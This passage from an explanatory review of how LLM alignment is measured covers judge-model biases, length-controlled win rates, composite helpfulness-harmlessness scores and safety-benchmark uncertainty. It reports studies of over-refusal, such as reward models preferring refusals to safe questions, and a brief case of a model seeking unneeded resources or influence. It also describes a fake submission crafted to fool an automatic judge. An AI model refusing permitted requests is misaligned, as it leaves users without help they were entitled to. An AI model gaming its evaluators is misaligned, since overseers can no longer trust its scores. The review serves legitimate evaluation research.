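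Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for these circles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. They chose four groups of three models with different gaps in ability and used two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and they averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences ran in a circle:

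| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One well ahead, two close together | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close together, one well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close together | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Three coin tosses would produce a circle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not far from guessing. It often favoured an answer because of its position, and the order of the answers affected at least one verdict on over 96% of the instructions. Position explains only part of the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo produced some circles even on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its preference.

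Most of this cancelled out over all 805 instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and found no circle of models in which each beat the next overall, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

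A difference of a few points can reorder models of similar quality. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. These figures overstate the instability, because a model that moves up one place also shifts its neighbour. Still, ranking third rather than fifth on such a leaderboard means little unless the result holds for several baselines.

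One remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with human votes from 82.1% to 86.3%. A model's rating then depends less on any single opponent, but it still depends on which opponents are included. The ratings also put the models in a single order even when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

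Changing the judge's instructions was less effective. A checklist slightly reduced the number of circles, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or allowing ties increased it. A later paper, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reports a larger benefit when the judge writes its criteria once per question and applies them to every pair of answers. This suggests that judges often change their criteria from one pair to the next.

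### AlpacaEval and the long answer

AlpacaEval is also the best-documented case of a judge rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers at Stanford developed it to track progress on their model, Alpaca. In the second version, GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. The developers knew that the judge favored long answers, but did not correct for it at first because human raters favored them too. In their validation data, reproduced in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4 and 65.7% for a single human.

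The preference for longer answers became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard and developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself. With no special instruction, its win rate is 50% by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

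To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the judge's preference from three factors: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's answer, and how difficult the instruction was. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

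After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% when wordy and 41.9% when concise. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and several open models with long answers fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the human voting site now called LMArena, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, that increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the reduced sensitivity to length is clear.

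Length-controlled win rates can also be manipulated. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the formula would treat their losses as an effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A safeguard reduced the length-controlled rate only to 12.2%. The researchers also note that they did not try to fix other faults of judge models.

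Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* how serious the other faults could be. They submitted a fake "model" that ignored every instruction and always returned the same uninformative text. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. The text had to be designed to mislead the judge, since ordinary constant texts, including ones containing self-praise, scored below 1%. The length correction raised the fake model's win rate from 76.9% because its text was short.

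This result shows that a high win rate doesn't prove the answers are any good, though it doesn't make win rates from honest submissions worthless. The leaderboard now labels the fake model as adversarial. According to Klu, the maintainers last updated the leaderboard in December 2024 and added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025. The new judge's scores can't be compared with the old ones.

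Length may also have inflated some of the Aligner figures, such as the large helpfulness gain for Claude 2, whose answers more than tripled in length. Ji and colleagues warned GPT-4 about padding, but that doesn't show how much of the gain would remain at equal length. Length probably affected their harmlessness figures less, because it had very little effect on the verdicts in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tests judge models on safety comparisons.

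### Style, knowledge and safety

A judge that favors long answers might still reward the right qualities once length is controlled for. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether win rates track more concrete measures of alignment. Their benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests that have known correct answers, with 152,380 items in total. It covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which they use as rough stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

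In one experiment, they took three models that had already learned to follow instructions and trained them further on human-style preferences. The table shows the scores before and after:

| Original training data | Arena-Hard win rate | Safety | Instruction following | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
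| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The win rate rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. World knowledge fell in all three. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved in every case, but only the Magpie model gained more than a point. Someone who saw only the win rates would have expected much greater progress and would not have guessed that world knowledge had fallen.

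To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked it to compare answers on five criteria as well as overall. They repeated this with four judge models. On average, style scores correlated at 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. These correlations are hard to interpret because a judge that favors an answer overall may also score it higher on every criterion. Most of the models being judged also had nearly the same safety score, which leaves little variation to correlate.

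A second test is more convincing because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers themselves. They damaged their best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with the facts intact, lowered it by 96%.

In their abstract, Feuer and colleagues state that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That claim is stronger than some of their results support, because Arena-Hard scores for eight leading models correlated weakly (0.40 and 0.51) with two large collections of conventional tests. Feuer and colleagues also caution that they studied only one judge-based benchmark, and most of their models were versions of a single small Llama model.

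Later work supports parts of this criticism. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, lists a preference for headings, bullet points and other formatting among the main biases of judge models, and warns that this preference can outweigh content. Yorke tested whether instructions can change a judge's priorities. She had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard questions, first under the standard instructions and then under ones that put accuracy above helpfulness. The overall score moved by only 0.49 points. The two models may have been about equally accurate, or the judge's priorities may be hard to change. Arena-Hard's official set-up now includes a statistical correction for style, similar to AlpacaEval's correction for length.

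Judge models remain a good substitute for asking people which answer they like. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a correlation of over 0.9 between Arena-Hard's ranking of 23 models and the ranking from human votes, although AlpacaEval and several other benchmarks match human votes less closely than they did at release. But Feuer and colleagues found a gap between what people like and what is safe or true, and this evidence doesn't address it. AlpacaEval's developers similarly warn, in the notes to tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, the software behind the benchmark, that it does not measure the risks a model could cause.

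### The case for win rates

The objection about size assumes that each answer has a numerical quality that the win rate ignores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether such a number exists. For most open-ended tasks, nobody observes one. Raters say which of two answers they prefer, and researchers infer a score by assuming a Bradley–Terry model. In the example at the start of this section, the forty losses were worth −10 points each. The verdicts alone are equally consistent with −1, which would change the average from −3.4 to +0.2 and leave the win rate at 60%.

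The choice of measure also affects which methods look good. Best-of-N is a simple technique in which a model writes several answers and a learned scoring model picks one. Earlier theoretical work had found it suboptimal for achieving a high average score. Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal for win rate when the number of answers is well chosen, which may explain why it works so well in practice.

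This is a good reply where quality is a matter of preference, as with a poem or a friendly message. It is much weaker for harmlessness. The size of the harm from a wrong drug dose or working malware doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and evaluators can at least estimate it on a severity scale, as Bai and colleagues did with their ratings from 0 to 4. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a scoring model can be right about nearly every pair and still lead to a large loss in average quality.

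Zhang and Ranganath give the most general defence of win rate. They prove that only a form of win rate is consistent with both the raters' preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs. A common alternative is to measure how accurately a model ranks a fixed set of answer pairs. They point out that the model might rarely write those answers itself, and that good accuracy on them has little connection with a good win rate.

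In their framework, a win rate should change with the opponent, because a model can only be better relative to something else. They also prove that if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the model that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. Real judges violate that assumption whenever their preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model trained to beat one opponent might then lose to another. This should be a minor problem for finding the best model with a judge as consistent as GPT-4 Turbo, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the other models will rank in the same order against every opponent.

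Neither defence covers what the judge rewards. Zhang and Ranganath take as given the preferences of whatever people or judge model the user has chosen. A judge that penalises sarcasm far more than false statements would still produce a win rate that meets all their conditions.

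## What happens when helpfulness and harmlessness share one score?

The win rates discussed so far mostly measure one quality at a time, such as helpfulness. Many papers also publish a composite score, which combines measures of different qualities into one number. In alignment work, those qualities are usually helpfulness and harmlessness. The two can also be combined earlier and less visibly, in the instructions that raters follow or in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Combining them matters because the two aims often conflict.

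### The easy way to be harmless

Early in Anthropic's 2022 assistant project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the models recommended therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. On prompts designed to provoke harm, a model can probably get a very good score by replying "I can't answer that" every time. It only has to recognise a risky request, which is easier to learn than giving good help.

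The data Bai and colleagues collected made the problem worse. Workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid from comparisons that contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that behaves like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

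The same conflict appeared in the reward models. A model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it systematically scored the wrong answer higher. Training on both kinds of data helped, and larger models handled the mixture better.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the conflict in 54 small reward models built from GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They used Anthropic's data and trained a third of the models on helpfulness comparisons, a third on harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The table shows how often the models gave the better answer a higher score on XSTest, which contains dangerous prompts as well as safe ones:

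| Training data | Prompts the assistant should refuse | Prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The reward models trained only on harmlessness almost always preferred a refusal, even when the question was safe. Yet they averaged about 71% on the study's eight safety tasks, compared with 61% for the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Only two of the eight tasks specifically reward answering a safe prompt, so a developer choosing by the average would pick a reward model that teaches an assistant to refuse nearly everything.

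Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons, or individual computing units, that were most active for helpfulness and those most active for harmlessness. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. In the models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that served only one aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

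They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the single-aim models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two kinds of single-aim model tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions. Helpfulness tasks showed almost no pattern, so they give much weaker evidence of a conflict inside these neurons. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger reward models have been found to handle the mixture better, so the conflict may not be as strong in a modern model.

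### When raters penalise evasion

A harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness if raters have to mark down evasive answers, as they did for *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues added this rule because workers in the earlier project had rewarded evasion. Harmlessness Elo and the absolute harm score then gave conflicting results on whether one assistant was improving.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that the two measures can also rank different models as the most harmless. They trained three versions of a 175-billion-parameter assistant. One learned harmlessness from a list of specific principles. The other two learned it from general instructions to do what is best for humanity, and only one of these used additional human data on helpfulness.

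The version without helpfulness data became somewhat evasive after about 250 training steps. It appeared the least harmful of the three on the absolute scale from 0 to 4, and the version with specific principles was the most harmful. In head-to-head comparisons, the version with specific principles did slightly better than the general version with helpfulness data, while the evasive version's harmlessness Elo had dropped by step 750. Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the instruction about evasiveness and conclude that the measures "capture distinct notions of harmfulness".

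The instruction is reasonable, since an assistant that explains its refusals is more useful and easier to understand. But a reader who takes harmlessness Elo as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that the evasive model had become more dangerous, although the main change was that it had become more annoying. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, similarly has its judge give a harmlessness score of 0 to a simple refusal without an explanation, so the score depends on how well a model declines as well as on whether it does harm.

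### A vote between two aims

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on raters' comparisons and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If they pool helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the reward model receives the winner of each comparison but not the question that the rater was answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context". They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks the answers by their Borda count:

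BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × Σ p(a, b)

Here A is the set of possible answers, |A| is its size, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, whichever aim the rater had in mind. The sum runs over every answer b in A, including a, which ties with itself. The Borda count is therefore an answer's average chance of winning. It is named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same order.

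An invented example shows the consequences. Someone asks for help with something dangerous, and there are three possible answers. Raters judge helpfulness in 60% of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other 40%:

| Answer | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Weighted average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | −100 | −38.2 | 0.57 |
| General information | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
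| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The weighted average puts the full instructions far behind the other two answers. The Borda count puts them first, because they win every helpfulness comparison and there are more of those than harmlessness comparisons. The value of −100 has no effect, because a Borda count, like a win rate, doesn't depend on the size of a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, the Borda count averages an answer's percentile rank under each aim, and a percentile can't go below zero however bad the answer is. They add that ignoring extreme values can also be an advantage, for example when a few raters hold dangerous views very strongly.

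Real data are kinder than this example. In Anthropic's data, the harmlessness comparisons come from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harm, so a reward model can often tell from the prompt which aim applies. That may be why Bai and colleagues got reasonable results from a mixture. The clue is less reliable for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, often by making the request look legitimate. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, and also on ordinary helpfulness comparisons:

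| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes that the reward model should predict a distribution of values for each answer, such as a mean and a standard deviation, instead of one value. If an answer tends to win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, a wide distribution fits the data better than a narrow one. The paper reports r², the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context, which is information that affects the preferences but isn't given to the reward model, such as whether an answer was judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for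 the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so hidden context accounted for nearly half of the variation in the combined data. A second version of the method gave lower values in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distribution to choose answers. They ranked each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises any answer that is good by one standard and terrible by another. With the second version of their method, the reward model then gave the harmful answer the higher rank on 13.4% of jailbreaks, about half the rate of the standard model trained on the same data. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower.

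### Asking for two labels

Developers who are still collecting data can avoid the problem by asking workers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a worker who can give only one verdict has to decide how much each quality counts.

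Dai and colleagues had workers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they also collected a single overall preference on answers from the same round. Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. If chance agreement is 50%, the overall preference was 12 points better than chance and the helpfulness label 19 points better. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

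Workers disagreed less with separate labels, but they still disagreed in about a third of cases. Some of the extra disagreement about the overall preference may be legitimate, since two careful people can weigh the same risk differently. But a single label doesn't show whether workers disagreed about the facts or about how to weigh the risk.

Dai and colleagues also separated the two qualities in training, with one model trained to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then raised average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, and human raters scored the final model 364 Elo points above the original on helpfulness. They originally wanted the limit to apply to every answer, but that was too hard to guarantee. Average harm can stay below the limit even if a few answers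 are very harmful, as long as many others are harmless.

### Three F1 scores from OpenAI

Researchers who keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate during training may still combine them when they publish. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI method that breaks a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model classifies each statement as true or false, and a formula converts the results into a reward, which the researchers add to the usual helpfulness reward.

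In their abstract, Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for this method and 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data. In the introduction, they add a score of 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates. It usually combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy, but here the rates are safety, the share of answers without forbidden content, and usefulness, the share of safe prompts that the model does not refuse:

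F1 = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness)

It may seem strange that the model without any special safety data beat the one trained on human safety data. The separate rates, from the human evaluation, explain why:

| Model | Safety | Usefulness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |

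The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers, but it had the lowest F1 score of the three because it refused 15.3% of the safe prompts. The helpfulness-only model refused 1.9% of them and gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might assume that the lowest-scoring model was the least safe.

The order also depends on the prompts. Mu and colleagues tested the same models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on 198 safe prompts from XSTest. They don't combine these results, but the same formula gives the following:

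| Model | Safety on WildChat | Usefulness on XSTest | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | 96.03% | 99.5% | 97.7 |
| Human safety data | 99.82% | 95.5% | 97.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 69.34% | 99.5% | 81.7 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards and the model trained on human safety data score only 0.1 points apart, and the helpfulness-only model is far behind. That small gap hides a large difference in behaviour, since the model with rule-based rewards gave unsafe answers 22 times as often as the one trained on human safety data (3.97% against 0.18%).

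These results still support Mu and colleagues' main claim, that their method balances the two aims well. It was the only one of the three methods to reach 96% on both measures in both tests. Their paper also contains a good argument for F1. After their first training run on human data, the model scored 100% on safety but refused every safe prompt in the test. The ordinary average of 100% and 0% is 50%, which might suggest a mediocre model, whereas the F1 score is zero.

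### Same score, ten times as many unsafe answers

F1 is good at exposing a model that fails completely on one side. It is much less informative about models that do fairly well on both. The table compares two invented models with one that refuses everything:

| Model | Safety | Usefulness | Arithmetic mean | F1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.85 |
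| Permissive | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The cautious and permissive models have the same F1 score, but the permissive one gives 10 unsafe answers in every 100 instead of 1. It also refuses fewer safe prompts, 7 in every 100 instead of 15. That tradeoff might be good for a tool that helps novelists but terrible for one that gives medical advice.

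The arithmetic mean is slightly higher for the cautious model, and the minimum is clearly higher for the permissive one. Neither rate can be lower than the minimum, but the minimum doesn't show how high the other rate is. The cautious model's safety could fall from 99% to 85% without changing its minimum.

F1 also has built-in weights that few readers would guess. For small changes, one point of safety counts as much as (usefulness / safety)² points of usefulness. This is 0.74 for the cautious model, so F1 gives less weight to safety than to usefulness when the model is already quite safe. Removing the model's last unsafe answers, from 99% to 100% safety, would raise F1 by 0.42 points, while one more point of usefulness would raise it by 0.58.

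Harmonic means remain popular. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for them, that a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low value on the other. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses one for AI agents, a "Helpfulness Safety score" that combines success on harmless tasks with one minus the score for completing harmful ones. The separate figures in its appendix are more informative because they suggest that the safeguards lowered scores on harmless tasks mostly by making the agents refuse, and less by making them fail at tasks they attempted.

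*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) takes a plain average of two error rates. One method in its comparison let only 5.46% of attacks succeed but refused 75.96% of safe prompts, an average of 40.7%. A model that let 75.96% of attacks succeed and refused 5.46% of safe prompts would have the same average. It would also have the same F1 score, because the harmonic mean penalises imbalance regardless of which rate is worse.

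### A ranking that depends on the safety score

When a combined score also covers other abilities, the definition of safety can decide which method scores highest. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) studies model merging, in which developers combine the parameters of several specialised models into one. Its method, also called SLIM, searches for the mixture with the highest average over five areas: following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. The safety score is the share of harmful prompts that the merged model refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100.

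Jeong and colleagues saw this weakness and examined it in an appendix. They gave the merged models 940 harmless prompts and recalculated the averages in two ways. In one, the safety score was the mean of the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the acceptance rate on harmless ones. In the other, they left safety out. For mixtures of Llama models, the results for SLIM and two rival search methods were:

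| Safety score in the average | SLIM | Evolutionary merging | Bayesian optimisation | SLIM's rank out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 47.3 | 45.7 | 42.8 | 1 |
| Adjusted for over-refusal | 48.1 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 2 |
| None | 40.2 | 44.0 | 41.4 | 3 |

SLIM's merged Llama model had the highest refusal rates for both harmful prompts (75.6%) and harmless ones (16.3%). The comparison with this version of evolutionary merging isn't quite even, because it tested 200 mixtures and SLIM tested 36. Among the methods limited to 36 mixtures, SLIM still ranked first after the adjustment for over-refusal. The adjustment mattered less for mixtures of Gemma models, where SLIM's rank only moved between fourth and third.

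The weight on safety also affects what goes into the merged model. When all five areas counted equally, SLIM's Llama mixture was 70% instruction-following specialist and 30% safety specialist. At three quarters of the original safety weight, the predicted share of the safety model fell to 13%, and at half the weight it fell to zero. The Gemma mixture kept some of its safety model until the weight reached zero. These are predictions from a fitted formula, and Jeong and colleagues did not build and test the alternative mixtures. Still, they suggest that a modest change to the weights in a composite score can remove a model's safety component.

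### Trade-off curves

Researchers can plot each model as a point, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other, instead of merging the two rates. A model that is at least as good as another on both axes and better on one is the better choice, however the reader weights the two. The models that no other model beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires a judgement about whether safety or usefulness matters more.

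*STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about safety rules. For one model, the full method achieved a safety score of 93.6 with 11.6% over-refusal, while a version without the general rules achieved 92.9 with 15.9% over-refusal. The full method did better on both measures, so choosing between the two doesn't require a composite score.

OpenAI's three models are harder to rank. In the human evaluation, no model beats another on both measures, so all three are on the frontier and the data alone can't rank them. On the public prompts, however, the model trained with rule-based rewards was as useful as the helpfulness-only model and much safer, so it ranks higher of the two there.

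A single point per method can still mislead, because most methods have a setting that makes a model more or less cautious. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer in their training data, and saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A new method that looks safer than an old one may just have a more cautious setting. To check this, researchers have to test each method at several settings and compare the resulting curves.

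Dai and colleagues tested the usual way of combining two rewards, which subtracts the harm score, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the helpfulness score. They trained models with seven weights from 0.01 to 100 and plotted their win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness against the original model. The lowest weights gave too much priority to helpfulness and the highest to harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, outperformed both. This is stronger evidence for Safe RLHF than a comparison with one badly chosen weight would have been. Bai and colleagues similarly plotted snapshots from each training run for *Constitutional AI* and found that their new models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

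Curves have drawbacks. Each point may require another training run, which is expensive for a large model. If two curves cross, neither method is better overall. The comparison also depends on what the axes measure. The harmlessness axis for *Constitutional AI* is the Elo score that penalises evasion, so part of the distance between the curves may reflect how the models refuse.

### Doesn't every release decision imply a weighting?

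Defenders of composite scores can reply that developers have to choose one model. Anyone who releases the model trained with rule-based rewards instead of the one trained on human safety data accepts 2.7 more unsafe answers per 100 in exchange for 12.3 fewer refusals per 100 safe prompts. That choice implies a weighting even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down at least lets others criticize it.

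This is a good argument for explicit weights, but F1 doesn't provide them, because its weights follow from the formula and change with the scores. A weighted average is clearer, and readers can work out how far its weights would have to change to alter the ranking. In OpenAI's human evaluation, the model trained on human safety data overtakes the helpfulness-only model once a point of safety is worth more than 2.1 points of usefulness. It overtakes the model with rule-based rewards above 4.5 points. Many people would consider an unsafe answer more than 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, at least for some subjects, and would therefore reverse the published order.

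The right weights also depend on how common each kind of request is. If 100 of 10,000 requests are risky and the rest are safe, then at the rates in the human evaluation, the model with rule-based rewards would give about 3 more unsafe answers and about 1,220 fewer refusals than the one trained on human safety data. It would avoid about 450 refusals for each additional unsafe answer, which makes rule-based rewards look much better. But this calculation overstates the benefit, because the test deliberately includes safe prompts that look dangerous, and models refuse ordinary requests far less often. To set the weights, a developer would need to know the real mix of requests, which differs between products.

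One weighting may not suit even a single product. *Pragma-VL* instructs its judge to give helpfulness all the weight when a request is completely harmless, half when it falls in a grey area, 30% when it is clearly risky but not extremely dangerous, and none when it is extremely dangerous. These weights are explicit and sensible, but the judge first has to put each request in the right category. A mistake there changes the score, and readers can't detect it from the total.

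Some decisions don't fit a weighted average. A developer might require an unsafe-answer rate below 1% and then choose the most useful model that qualifies. Under that rule, the cautious model in the earlier example narrowly fails and the permissive one fails by a wide margin, although their F1 scores are equal.

Publishing the separate rates leaves all these options open, since readers can calculate a composite from the rates but can't recover the rates from a composite. Researchers can also publish both, as OpenAI did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe, which of two answers was more helpful, and which struck the better balance. They were much more likely to prefer the new model on balance. That preference depends on the reviewers' own unstated weights, but the separate safety scores, 0.90 for the new model and 0.87 for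 the old one in a controlled comparison, show that the reviewers were not favoring a less safe model.

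## How much of a reported gain is measurement error?

OpenAI's new model scored 0.90 for safety and the old one 0.87. Whether that gap reflects a real difference depends on how many answers the reviewers judged and how consistently. The same is true of the other scores discussed so far. Ji and colleagues would have reported somewhat different gains for Aligner if they had used a different set of 700 prompts, a different judge model or a different training run. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms and methods for estimating how large such differences are likely to be.

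### What is the measurand?

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international scientific and standards organisations, publishes the main international documents on measurement. According to its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a measurement result normally consists of a value and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is the range of values the measured quantity could reasonably have, given all known sources of error. Metrologists call the exact quantity a measurement is meant to determine the measurand.

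JCGM's vocabulary of metrology gives the example of a steel rod, which is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C. Anyone who wants its length at 20 °C but measures it in a warmer room has to correct the result. A language model's behaviour also depends on its settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it would seek resources or influence it didn't need. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points below that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points, so a claim about how safe this model is has to specify the setting.

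The commentary *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* concludes that analysts should announce at the start of a publication what they intend to measure. For harmlessness, this is harder than it sounds. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, meaning the judge model, its instructions and its threshold, and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. They generated each answer once and gave it to all five scorers. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

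| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that violates the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The answers are the same in every row, so the whole range from 12% to 97% comes from the scorers. Across all the prompt sets, a typical model's unsafe rate varied more with the scorer (a standard deviation of 15.5 points) than with the prompts (9.9 points). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison only suggestive because it covers 13 models.

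The models' rankings varied less than their rates of unsafe answers. The safest model had one of the three lowest rates under every combination ranked, while one model specialised in finance moved across nine positions. The benchmarks also agreed better on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy or hate, where two benchmarks might not measure the same thing.

When a judge sorts answers into harmful and harmless classes instead of reading a scale, the share of answers in each class is still a quantity and can have a standard error. The classifications themselves also have uncertainty, and the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) gives it a separate term in a new chapter on classifications.

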